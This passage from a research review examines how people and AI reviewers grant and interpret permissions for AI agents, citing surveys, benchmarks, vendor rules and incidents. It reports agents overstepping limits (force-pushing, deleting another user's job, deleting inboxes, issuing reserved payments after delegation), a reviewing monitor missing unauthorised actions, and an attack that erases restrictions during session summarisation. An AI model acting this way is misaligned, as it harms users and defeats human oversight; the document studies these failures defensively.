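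The survey relies on self-reports and didn't establish whether any particular approval was a mistake. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. Some developers may also pay less attention to prompts because they watch the agent instead, since 57% said they followed its output and intervened when necessary. The most common reason for intervening, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to notice an agent doing the wrong job more readily than one about to run a dangerous command, though misunderstandings are probably also more common.

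### Prompts that show a command but not its effects

Reading a permission prompt carefully helps only if the prompt contains the information a person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Some described actual damage and others possible attacks or weaknesses. User review was part of the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports fell into both groups.

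In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command for editing files in place. Choosing that option would have allowed Codex to use the same command on other files later without asking again.

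Short commands can be just as hard to judge, because the user may understand every word of a prompt and still not know what they are allowing. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but its effect depends on what the script contains. A command that builds a program may run code from an outside package, and that code could read the user's private keys.

These reports can't show how often such failures happen, because people rarely post about agents that work as intended. But they help explain the behaviour in the surveys. If people can't see what a command will do, reading it more slowly helps little, and turning the prompts off removes less protection than it appears to. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

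### Commands, plans, consequences and rules

An approval can cover a single command, a plan for the whole task, the consequence of an action, or all future actions of a certain kind. No experiment has compared all four with the same people and tasks, but the existing evidence suggests that people understand commands least. Understanding a command requires technical knowledge, people are asked to approve many of them, and a command's effects often depend on files that the approval prompt doesn't show.

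People engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of the requests. Some users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans. Plans also leave out details, and Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the low-level details of a call. In the Lisbon example, a user could approve the plan "book a hotel near the venue" and the agent could still book the wrong week.

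A sensible plan can make people less critical of the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people whether a web agent's finished answers were correct. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable. The study was small, and the tasks differed between displays. In a follow-up experiment, a new interface based on requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

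Taking part in the planning may not help much either. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users helped plan a task and could then correct each step as the assistant carried it out. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, this experiment found that involvement in planning didn't lead people to trust the assistant appropriately. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested checkpoints during the task with 48 people. The checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them, but these results don't show whether people stopped more unwanted actions.

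The best direct evidence favours showing people the consequences of the actions they approve. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv` and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

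| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the last version, the screen quoted the user's restriction and explained that the attachment was "built from raw invoice rows", but left the reviewer to decide whether sending the file would break the restriction. Most of the improvement came in earlier versions, as people received more information. Stating the consequence reduced wrong approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the true effect could be zero. It also didn't help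 when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either display. Half of all the requests in the study were forbidden, far more than a normal user would see, and people who rarely see a bad request may stop reading the consequences too.

Yan's prompts already described consequences in plain language, and participants still approved 40% to 67% of the overreach. They could see that the assistant would spend $25 on a lounge pass, but the prompt didn't remind them that nobody had asked for one. Hossain and colleagues displayed the original restriction next to the action in their two more successful versions. People probably judge a consequence best when they can compare it with what they asked for. For the Lisbon booking, the prompt could read "You asked for something reasonable. This room costs €240 a night and you can't cancel it." This wouldn't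 define "reasonable", but the user could answer the prompt without understanding a payment request.

Before a permission prompt can state what an action will do, someone has to work that out correctly, which is easy for a hotel price and hard for a script that runs other programs. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, so the user sees which files actually changed. The user still gets a prompt before an agent reads sensitive files. But a long list of changes can also be hard to check, and more than half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed had trouble reviewing large code changes.

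Standing rules require the most foresight, since people have to judge actions they haven't seen. In Yan's experiment, no necessary action involved private information, so "never" would have been the perfect rule for that category, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known that no necessary action would need private information, and "never" rules in the other categories blocked 11 necessary actions. "Ask" was a reasonable answer to a question as broad as "may the assistant spend money?" A rule may also stop suiting the person who set it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that users were much less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake.

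Narrower rules might work better, and Yan suggests the software could propose them. For example, if a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the assistant could offer to stop asking about that person while still asking about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and shouldn't by themselves count as evidence of what someone wants. Asking the user to confirm the new rule helps only if they read that prompt more carefully than the ones before it. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved the dangerous command 86% of the time. A system that treated those approvals as preferences would have learned to stop asking about the command.

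## How models read an ambiguous permission

People often miss unwanted actions at the approval prompt, so preventing those actions depends heavily on how the acting model understands the request and how a reviewing model later interprets it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their models should interpret what a user has allowed.

### OpenAI's rules for the acting model

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The Spec ranks the instructions a model receives from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI explains that the part on this ranking also covers instructions that leave an agent to fill in details.

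OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) required the model to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. Because almost any action could be justified as something the user would have wanted, OpenAI also barred the model from pursuing goals in ways that the instructions didn't directly state or logically require. For example, if a user described trouble with a colleague, the model could suggest what to say but could not message the colleague. Fuller argued that reading a rule by its purpose can widen or narrow it. OpenAI wanted its models to use purpose mainly to narrow a permission.

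Two worked examples in the 2025 edition resemble the Lisbon request. In one, a user asks for a business trip to London, gives the dates and the part of the city, and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. In the recommended reply, the assistant lists its plans, including a $4,000 budget the user never mentioned, and asks whether they are right before booking anything.

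In the other example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete "old promotional emails from the last 6 months". This is more specific than "tidy up my old email" and plainly asks for deletion, but OpenAI still counted immediate deletion as a violation. The recommended reply offers to archive the promotions instead and to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. The caution seems justified, because the user's wording could mean promotions that arrived in the last six months or ones at least six months old.

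OpenAI replaced this edition in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wrote that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants. An assistant that remembered the user's last three hotel bookings, all at about €110 a night, would have a much better idea of what the user means by "reasonable". But that idea would be wrong if an employer had paid for those rooms and the user were paying for this one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should not generalise too far from such context or let it override the details of a request.

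The new edition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also lets the model point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but doesn't count the model's forecast of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. This matters when the intended scope of a permission isn't settled. When the conference moves to Porto, for example, a model might correctly predict that the user would want a room there, but under this rule it would still have to ask.

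OpenAI made two other changes that directly affect permissions. First, the model may not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or achieving it indirectly. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues suspected his agent of doing this. Second, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects to a lower level of authority, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets that change, though it may make little practical difference.

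His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness if the model relies heavily on examples to understand general words such as "intent". OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes, so the rules are evidence of what the company wants, not of how its models read a request.

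### Anthropic's rules for the reviewing model

Anthropic has published rules for the model that checks Claude Code's actions in auto mode. The reviewing model first has to work out what an action would do. If the agent writes a command into a file and then runs the file, the reviewing model must judge the command inside. Next, it compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorised.

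Anthropic tells the reviewing model that any action the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if it relates to the user's goal. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorise deleting a batch of branches, and "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix because it is a question.

In another case from the company's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched for jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had allowed the agent to cancel a job, but the agent had chosen which one, and that job might have belonged to someone else. Auto mode is meant to block actions like this.

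The same standard, applied literally to the Lisbon request, would leave the assistant almost nothing to do. A user who writes "Book me something reasonable" is asking the assistant to choose, so any hotel it picks is one it chose by itself. The standard works better for programming because Anthropic applies it strictly only to actions that could do real damage. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, since developers can usually undo those edits. A model that reviews travel bookings would have to distinguish choices the user left to the agent from choices the agent made without being asked.

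Applying the rule about questions also takes judgment. Nearly everyone who types "Could you book me a room?" to an assistant is making a request, even though the sentence is phrased as a question.

Anthropic also tested its decision to show the reviewing model only the user's messages and the tool calls. When the reviewing model was shown the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Adding the acting model's messages and tool results to the user's messages and tool calls made it worse at catching overreach, perhaps partly because a longer transcript is harder to read. The user's messages help the reviewing model recognise requested work, but it can also mistake something in them for permission.

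### Mistaking a related approval for consent

This kind of mistake explains most of auto mode's known failures. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do something the company's employees hadn't authorised. Either the employee had refused the action at the time, or someone had flagged it afterwards. The reviewing model let about nine of these actions (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%.

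In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history. The reviewing model recognised that this was destructive but treated the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the model treated that single approval as a general one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

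The reviewing model works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second reconsiders only the actions the first flagged, and reasons before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage allows nearly all the harmless actions that the first would have blocked, but also about one in ten of the unauthorised ones. Thinking for longer evidently doesn't make a model stricter about consent, and may give it more chances to find something in the conversation that looks like approval.

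Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one action in every 1,000 is unauthorised. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewing model would correctly block 83 unauthorised ones and miss 17, but it would also block about 400 harmless ones. Roughly five out of six blocks would be mistakes, and a user who noticed this might start to distrust all of them.

The reviewing model behind these figures ran on Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. In the company's August test with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. That result can't replace the 17%, which comes from cases where the question was what the user had allowed.

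### An experiment on unstated limits

Errors by the reviewing model matter less if the acting model rarely exceeds its permissions. Qu and colleagues tested acting models by running programming agents with their permission checks switched off, so nothing would stop an action the agent wrongly judged to be allowed. AmPermBench, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, instead tests auto mode's permission check.

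In formal terms, Qu and colleagues' definition of an overeager operation *op* is:

Overeager(*op*) ≡ *op* ∉ *A* and (*W*(*op*) ≠ ∅ or *R*(*op*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅)

Here *A* is the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. *W*(*op*) is everything the operation changes, *R*(*op*) is everything it reads, and *S* is a list of sensitive places fixed in advance, such as the folder that holds a computer's login keys. *A* has the same role as the intended scope *I*, but these tests had no real users, so *A* is the researchers' view of what a typical user would mean.

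They began with 101 scenarios designed by experts, covering 24 types of overreach, and generated five variants of each. Every scenario contains *traps*, which are unauthorised actions that a program can detect, such as deleting a particular file. A scenario is useful only if careful agents set off fewer traps than careless ones, so the researchers scripted a cautious, a moderate and an overeager way of doing each task. If *T* is the set of traps that each script sets off, a scenario had to satisfy

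*T*(cautious) ⊆ *T*(moderate) ⊆ *T*(overeager), with *T*(cautious) ≠ *T*(overeager)

Of 505 candidates, 500 passed and the other five were duplicates, so the requirement about traps excluded nothing. That makes it weaker evidence of quality than it sounds. It also can't show whether real users would draw the boundary where the researchers did.

A smaller set of 76 scenarios tested the effect of stating the limits. Each came in two versions that differed only in a block of text headed "Scope of consent", which told the agent what it was allowed to do. The researchers ran both versions in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and with two models from Chinese companies, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent set off at least one trap.

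| Model in Claude Code | With the statement | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% | 17.1 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% | 17.2 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% | 11.9 points |

All three differences are statistically significant, although the one for Sonnet 4.6 is only barely so (*p* = 0.035). For GLM-4.6, overreach rose from 0 to 13 of the 76 scenarios.

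These differences weren't stable. With a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7 overreached in 6.6% of the scenarios without the statement, compared with 21.1% the first time. The main set of 500 scenarios varied how explicit the limits were, along with four other features, including the style of the request and the number of files. In that set, GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of scenarios that didn't mention limits, 12.2% of those where a project file hinted at them, and 11.8% of those that stated them. The effect shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Differences of this size between the three groups would often arise by chance (*p* = 0.78).

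Qu and colleagues attribute this to dilution from varying the other features. But varying other features at random usually makes an average effect harder to detect, not smaller. It seems more likely that the 76 scenarios, which the researchers selected by hand, were unusually sensitive to the statement. They partly accept this, since they call the larger figure an upper bound. The statements in the two sets may also have differed in how much information they gave the agent. Stating limits probably helps a great deal in some situations, but the benefit in an average situation could be close to zero.

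### Matching text or using information

The researchers go further and argue that when a prompt spells out the authorised scope, the agent "stops inferring boundaries and starts pattern-matching declaration text". On this account, a model that respects a stated limit has compared its planned action with a list without understanding the permission.

A simpler explanation is that the statement gives the agent information it didn't have. A person asked to clean up a folder would also delete fewer of the wrong files after reading which ones to leave alone, and that wouldn't show that the person had stopped thinking about boundaries. Both explanations predict less overreach when the statement is present, so an experiment that only adds or removes the statement can't distinguish between them.

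Other experiments could test whether a model understands the reason for a limit or only matches its text. Researchers might protect one password file by name and leave a similar file unmentioned. A model that understood the reason would probably leave both files alone, while one that only matched text would avoid just the named file. Researchers might also include a statement about files unrelated to the task. If overreach still fell, the mere presence of a consent notice would be making the model careful, which neither explanation predicts.

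The argument does succeed as a criticism of benchmarks. A test that lists the forbidden actions in the prompt measures only whether an agent obeys stated limits, not how it would treat a request like "tidy up my old email" that states none.

### The software around the model

In the main set, overreach depended more on the software running the model than on how explicit the limits were. Qu and colleagues ran the same three models in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenHands, an open-source agent.

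| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

Sonnet 4.6 was among the most restrained models in OpenHands and the least restrained of all in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute the greater restraint in OpenHands to its design, which asks before continuing, whereas the other three frameworks let the agent go ahead by default. Asking first doesn't seem to have kept agents from finishing their work, since OpenHands also completed the most tasks.

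The products differ in many other ways, though, including their instructions to the model and the tools they offer. OpenHands also had ten minutes for each task while the others had five, and the researchers excluded its runs that timed out. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from asking.

OpenHands wasn't more careful with every kind of task either. In a repeat of the test that broke the results down by type of task, it overreached in 20% of runs that involved cleaning up files, compared with 8% for Claude Code. Those percentages come from only 50 and 25 runs respectively, but cleaning up files is the type of task closest to the mailbox example.

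The 27.7% figure also needs some caution. No whole number of runs out of 500 gives that percentage, so the researchers probably had fewer usable runs for this combination than they report. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code also overreached less seriously than the rate suggests. It set off 14 traps that the researchers rated critical, while GLM-4.6 set off 39 despite overreaching less than half as often.

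The study tested Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since superseded these models, so the rates describe an earlier generation. The large differences between products may last longer, because a company can change its model without changing how its software handles permission.

### Whether models and people draw the line in the same place

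A measured rate of overreach is only as reliable as the judgment of what counts as overreach. In Qu and colleagues' benchmark, a program makes that judgment, and two people checked it on 50 runs. The program had flagged 25 of them, while one person flagged 15 and the other 19. The two people agreed on 44 runs and disagreed on 6, so they must have both flagged 14.

The two people did not see each other's labels, but they saw the program's verdict first, which may have drawn their answers towards it. Even so, both flagged fewer runs than the program. All the disagreements with the program involved one type of scenario, about the timing of file changes, where a faulty test could set off a trap when no files remained at the end of the run. That type also had the highest rates of recorded overreach in Claude Code and Codex, so the published figures are probably somewhat too high.

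Groschupp, Lain and colleagues compared models with a much larger group of people in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), collecting 14,682 decisions by users about whether to allow access. Models matched the majority's decision in up to 86% of cases. When the researchers also gave a model an individual's written privacy preferences, it generally agreed with that person more often, but following those preferences sometimes meant going against good security practice.

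*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports a similar figure for predicting individuals. Its system correctly predicted 85.1% of users' permission decisions overall, and 94.4% of those where its confidence was high. Accuracy was 66.9% without any record of a person's earlier decisions. Much of the information needed to predict a decision was apparently about the person and couldn't be inferred from the request alone.

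A system with 85.1% accuracy that decided all 18 actions in a day like the one Yan simulated would get an average of 2.7 wrong. If its errors were independent, it would make no mistakes on only about 5% of such days. The errors also differ in importance, but a needless refusal to read a calendar lowers accuracy as much as an unwanted payment does.

A model that learns from people's past choices also learns their mistakes, such as the careless approvals in Anthropic's experiment. High agreement shows that a model can imitate how people answer permission requests, a useful ability that becomes harmful when people answer carelessly.

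The same model can also give different answers on different runs. A standing rule such as "never delete" works only if the software can identify which tools delete things, and Yan tested whether a model could label tools by the kind of action they perform. Of ten tools chosen because they were hard to label, half received different labels on repeated runs. For example, a mail tool might move messages to a folder that empties itself after 30 days. If the model labels it as deleting on one run and as filing on the next, the rule will block the tool the first time and allow it the second. The test doesn't show how common this is among ordinary tools, many of which have obvious labels.

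He, Nadeem and colleagues studied the same inconsistency in written rules for AI systems in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They tested two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to revise an ambiguous rule until its readers disagreed less about it, much as a government agency refines a regulation. The second was to give readers instructions for interpreting the rule, like the established principles courts use to read statutes. On 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations with chatbots, both remedies made a panel of interpreters' judgments more consistent.

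Consistency is useful because a user can't plan around a rule whose meaning varies from one run to the next, but a whole panel of models can agree on the wrong reading. If every model took "old" messages in the mailbox to mean those more than a year old, they would all delete hundreds that the user wanted to keep.

### When a model should ask

Asking the user avoids the need to predict, but it costs time and attention. The mailbox shows when this is worth it. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants a message deleted, and count the cost of leaving an unwanted message in place as 1. If deleting a wanted message costs *L* and interrupting the user costs *q*, the assistant should ask when

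*q* < min( (1 − *p*) × *L*, *p* )

The right-hand side is the expected loss from the better guess. For a message 30 months old, *p* was 84%. With *L* = 9, the expected loss is 1.44 for deleting the message and 0.84 for leaving it alone, so asking is worthwhile if the loss from the interruption is less than 0.84. If the assistant archives the message instead, a mistake is easy to correct and *L* might be only 0.5. The expected loss from acting then falls to 0.08, and asking is rarely worthwhile.

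In OpenAI's email example, the assistant's recommended reply proposed archiving because OpenAI told its models to minimise the irreversible harm that a misunderstanding could cause. It also told them to assume that users want roughly what an average reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions.

A good question can also settle many actions at once. Asking about each message would be impractical, but asking once what "old" means would help with thousands of them. Similarly, asking about the price limit for the hotel would help with every room the assistant considers.

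How the assistant phrases a question affects how much the answer shows about what the user wants. In OpenAI's London example, the user could accept the $4,000 budget, non-stop flights and 24-hour deadline with a single "yes". This is convenient, but it resembles a cookie notice with the boxes already ticked, and many users would probably accept $5,000 just as readily. "What is the most you want to spend?" takes more effort to answer, but the user would choose the figure.

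A question can even be a way of seeking wider permission. Qu and colleagues found that the people checking their results counted some of the agent's questions as overeager because of their phrasing. One example was "can I disable SSL verification?", which proposes turning off a security check. The automatic judge couldn't count these questions because the agent hadn't yet done anything.

Pochampally found with DelegationBench that models also hold back when people wouldn't. An agent that asks more often may overreach less, but if its extra questions are about the wrong actions, it annoys the user without preventing much overreach.

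In Anthropic's auto mode, the reviewing model can only allow an action or block it, so it can't ask what the user meant. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and has instructions to look for a safer approach without working around the refusal. The user is brought in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If the agent is running without an interface for asking the user, the program stops at that point instead. These limits keep interruptions rare, but when an ambiguous request causes a refusal, the request stays ambiguous and the agent has to guess again.

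The user may also be away when a question comes up. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that take continuing responsibility for a user's goals, with users defining beforehand what the agents can do on their own. An agent like this could find the last room near the Lisbon venue at 3 a.m., at twice the price the user had in mind. If the hotel offers free cancellation, the agent could reserve the room and ask about the price in the morning. If it doesn't, waiting could lose the room, and booking it could commit the user to a price they would have refused.

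## When a permission widens without being rewritten

An always-on agent may act for months on a permission that the user typed once. In that time, the provider may replace the model, the conversation may grow too long to keep in full, and other agents may take over part of the work. Even though its wording stays the same, the agent could start doing things under that permission that it would once have asked about.

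### A test for scope creep

Detecting scope creep through reinterpretation takes a comparison of two dates. If *C*₁ is the construed scope at one date and *C*₂ the construed scope at a later one, a kind of action *a* has crept in when

*a* ∉ *C*₁ and *a* ∈ *C*₂,

the text is the same at both dates, and the grantor has made no decision in between that covers *a*. In other words, the reader refused the action earlier, or stopped to ask, and now allows it, although the grantor has decided nothing new about it.

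Suppose a user writes in March, "Keep my inbox tidy, but ask before deleting anything personal." The assistant asks before deleting an airline receipt. In September it deletes a similar receipt without asking, though the user has never mentioned receipts. The permission has widened, because the assistant now reads it more broadly while the user's intended scope has stayed the same. If the assistant had deleted receipts from the first day, it would have misread the permission, but its reading would not have widened. If the user had told it in June that receipts could be deleted, that would have been a new permission, and the intended scope would have grown too.

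In a technical break-in, someone gets around the permission without changing how anyone reads it, for example by stealing an access token. The distinction between a break-in and a widened permission is less clear when an attacker influences how the reader interprets the permission. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that influences how software summarises a long session, so that the summary leaves out a legitimate restriction. The model then reads its permission more broadly, but it makes more sense to call this a break-in, since the remedy is to keep the attacker's text out.

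Random variation can also look like creep. Suppose an assistant deletes such receipts without asking 20% of the time, with no trend. If we picked two occasions at random, there would be a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that it asked on the first and deleted without asking on the second, and the same chance of the reverse. A single pair of actions is therefore weak evidence of creep. To show creep, someone would have to give the assistant the same request many times at both dates and find more changes towards allowing than towards refusing.

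### One approval becomes a precedent

Claude Code's reviewing model sometimes treated a single approval as a general one, though Anthropic says "one approval isn't a pattern". These cases come close to the test, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the roughly nine actions the model missed were like this, or whether the model would have blocked the same action before the approval.

Past approvals are some evidence of what a person wants. If a user has approved twenty hotel rooms under €120, an assistant may well be right to stop asking about the twenty-first. But nobody asked the user whether those answers should become a rule. Michael and Roesner criticise two of the systems they reviewed for updating their policies from users' answers without letting users prevent or undo the update. Yan describes two other designs. In Janus, an assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule,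 and a test with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Conleash reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs.

Ordinary software can also go beyond an approval, without any model interpreting it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) collects 17 security advisories about products that did more than an approval or policy covered. In 12, nothing had changed since the approval, so the product overstepped from the start. In the other five, the approval still applied after something it depended on changed, such as a script or a configuration entry. For example, a user might let an agent run `tidy.sh`, which archives newsletters, and someone might later edit the script to delete them. The agent could still run the script because the approved command is the same.

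OpenAI's toolkit for building agents ties each approval to one call and a fingerprint of the call's arguments, so the approval can't cover a different command. The approval would still cover the edited script, because the command and its arguments haven't changed.

### A request taken to waive a setting

A user can give two conflicting permissions, such as a setting that requires approval and a request that seems to supply it. This happened when the Claude chatbot created an email draft under the setting "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner had connected Claude to a Gmail account made for the experiment and watched the log of its tool calls in the browser. The call that created the draft was tagged `approvalRequired: false`.

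The researchers repeated the steps in fresh sessions and got the same result at least three times in June and July 2026. They told Anthropic about it on 2 July. Users of Claude Code can turn auto mode off, but Michael and Roesner found no way to turn off this behaviour in the chatbot except by blocking or disconnecting the tool.

There is a reasonable case for what Claude did. A person who types "draft an email to my landlord" has asked for a draft, so asking for approval would add little. The draft also stays in the user's own account until somebody sends it. But a person who chooses "Needs approval" over "Always allow" presumably wants to be consulted even about things they request, since otherwise the two settings would hardly differ. If software treats every request as approval of the actions needed to carry it out, the setting protects only against actions outside the task.

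The log shows that the system marked the call as needing no approval, but not why. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the prompt, but a model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong. The observation also doesn't meet the test for creep, because Michael and Roesner saw the same result each time, and nobody has shown that the chatbot used to ask before creating drafts under that setting. They documented a gap between a setting's label and its effect, which may have existed from the start.

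### A sentence paraphrased from one agent to the next

When an agent delegates a task, its description can keep the user's goal but omit a limit the user set. A user might say, "Find a hotel in Lisbon, but don't pay until I've seen the price." If the lead agent tells a second agent to "arrange a hotel in Lisbon", the second agent has no reason to wait until the user has seen the price before paying.

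*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for later approval. In one task, the agents had to check pending payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approved. The tools for issuing payments were available throughout, and nobody tried to mislead the agents. Averaged over five models, a single agent carried out reserved actions in 0.4% of tasks. Agents that passed work among themselves as equals did so in 0.7%, and agents working under supervisors in 11.7%. The rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three.

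Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how supervisors restate the user's request, but their figures support this for only some of the models. With three levels of supervisors, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the restriction had weakened or disappeared in only 1.3%. In nearly all of those violations, the agent apparently still had the restriction and acted anyway. The researchers used a model to judge whether the restriction had survived. When checked against human labels, it had found 83% of the losses, so missed losses probably can't explain a gap this large.

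OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern, and gives better evidence for the paraphrase route:

| Agents working under supervisors | Restriction weakened or lost | Reserved action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol throughout | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano throughout | 1.7% | 9.4% |

These figures are averages over four arrangements of supervisors. Sol often left out the restriction when it passed work on, but it generally avoided the reserved action even when the restriction was missing. Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, did much worse with instructions written by Sol than with its own. A company that tested only Sol would have seen almost no violations.

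The lead agent's first description of the task seems to affect whether restrictions survive more than the length of the chain does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model in which each handoff loses a share ε of the user's intent, so *k* handoffs lose 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. With an illustrative ε of 3%, five agents lose about 14%. If every handoff were equally risky, the first of three would account for about a third of the losses. However, Xu and colleagues found that 71.9% of the losses occurred at the first handoff, even in the deepest hierarchies.

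A real accident may have involved a handoff of this kind. In July 2026, according to Xu and colleagues, a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a second agent working under it deleted most of the user's home folder. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent that had full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised. This finding explains why the enforced scope was so wide, but it doesn't show whether the instruction changed when it was passed to the second agent.

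### An instruction lost as a session is condensed

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session nears that limit, the software usually has a model replace the conversation with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Summer Yue said her instruction to wait before touching her inbox was lost during compaction.

Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. In the screenshots that Willison reproduced, Yue told the agent three times within three minutes to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. She later called the episode a "rookie mistake".

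The public evidence for the cause is Yue's own account, which was uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. Reports differ on the damage. Fortune wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete her emails.

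If Yue's explanation is right, the case nearly passes the test. The agent waited for approval in the test inbox but not in the real one, though she had made no new decision. But the model no longer had her sentence, so it didn't reinterpret it. It still makes sense to treat this as a form of creep, since a user who rereads their messages will find the permission exactly as they wrote it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, an inbox to review and told it not to act until the user said so. After compaction, they sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that didn't authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email afterwards in 30 of them.

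Some of that increase could have come from the word "continue", which the agent hadn't received before compaction. But the agent deleted email in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) whose summaries kept the instruction, compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%), which suggests that losing the instruction contributed. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. In the printed example session, the summary had recast the task as deleting promotional and spam email, so the agent would have had to weigh the repeated instruction against a new description of the job.

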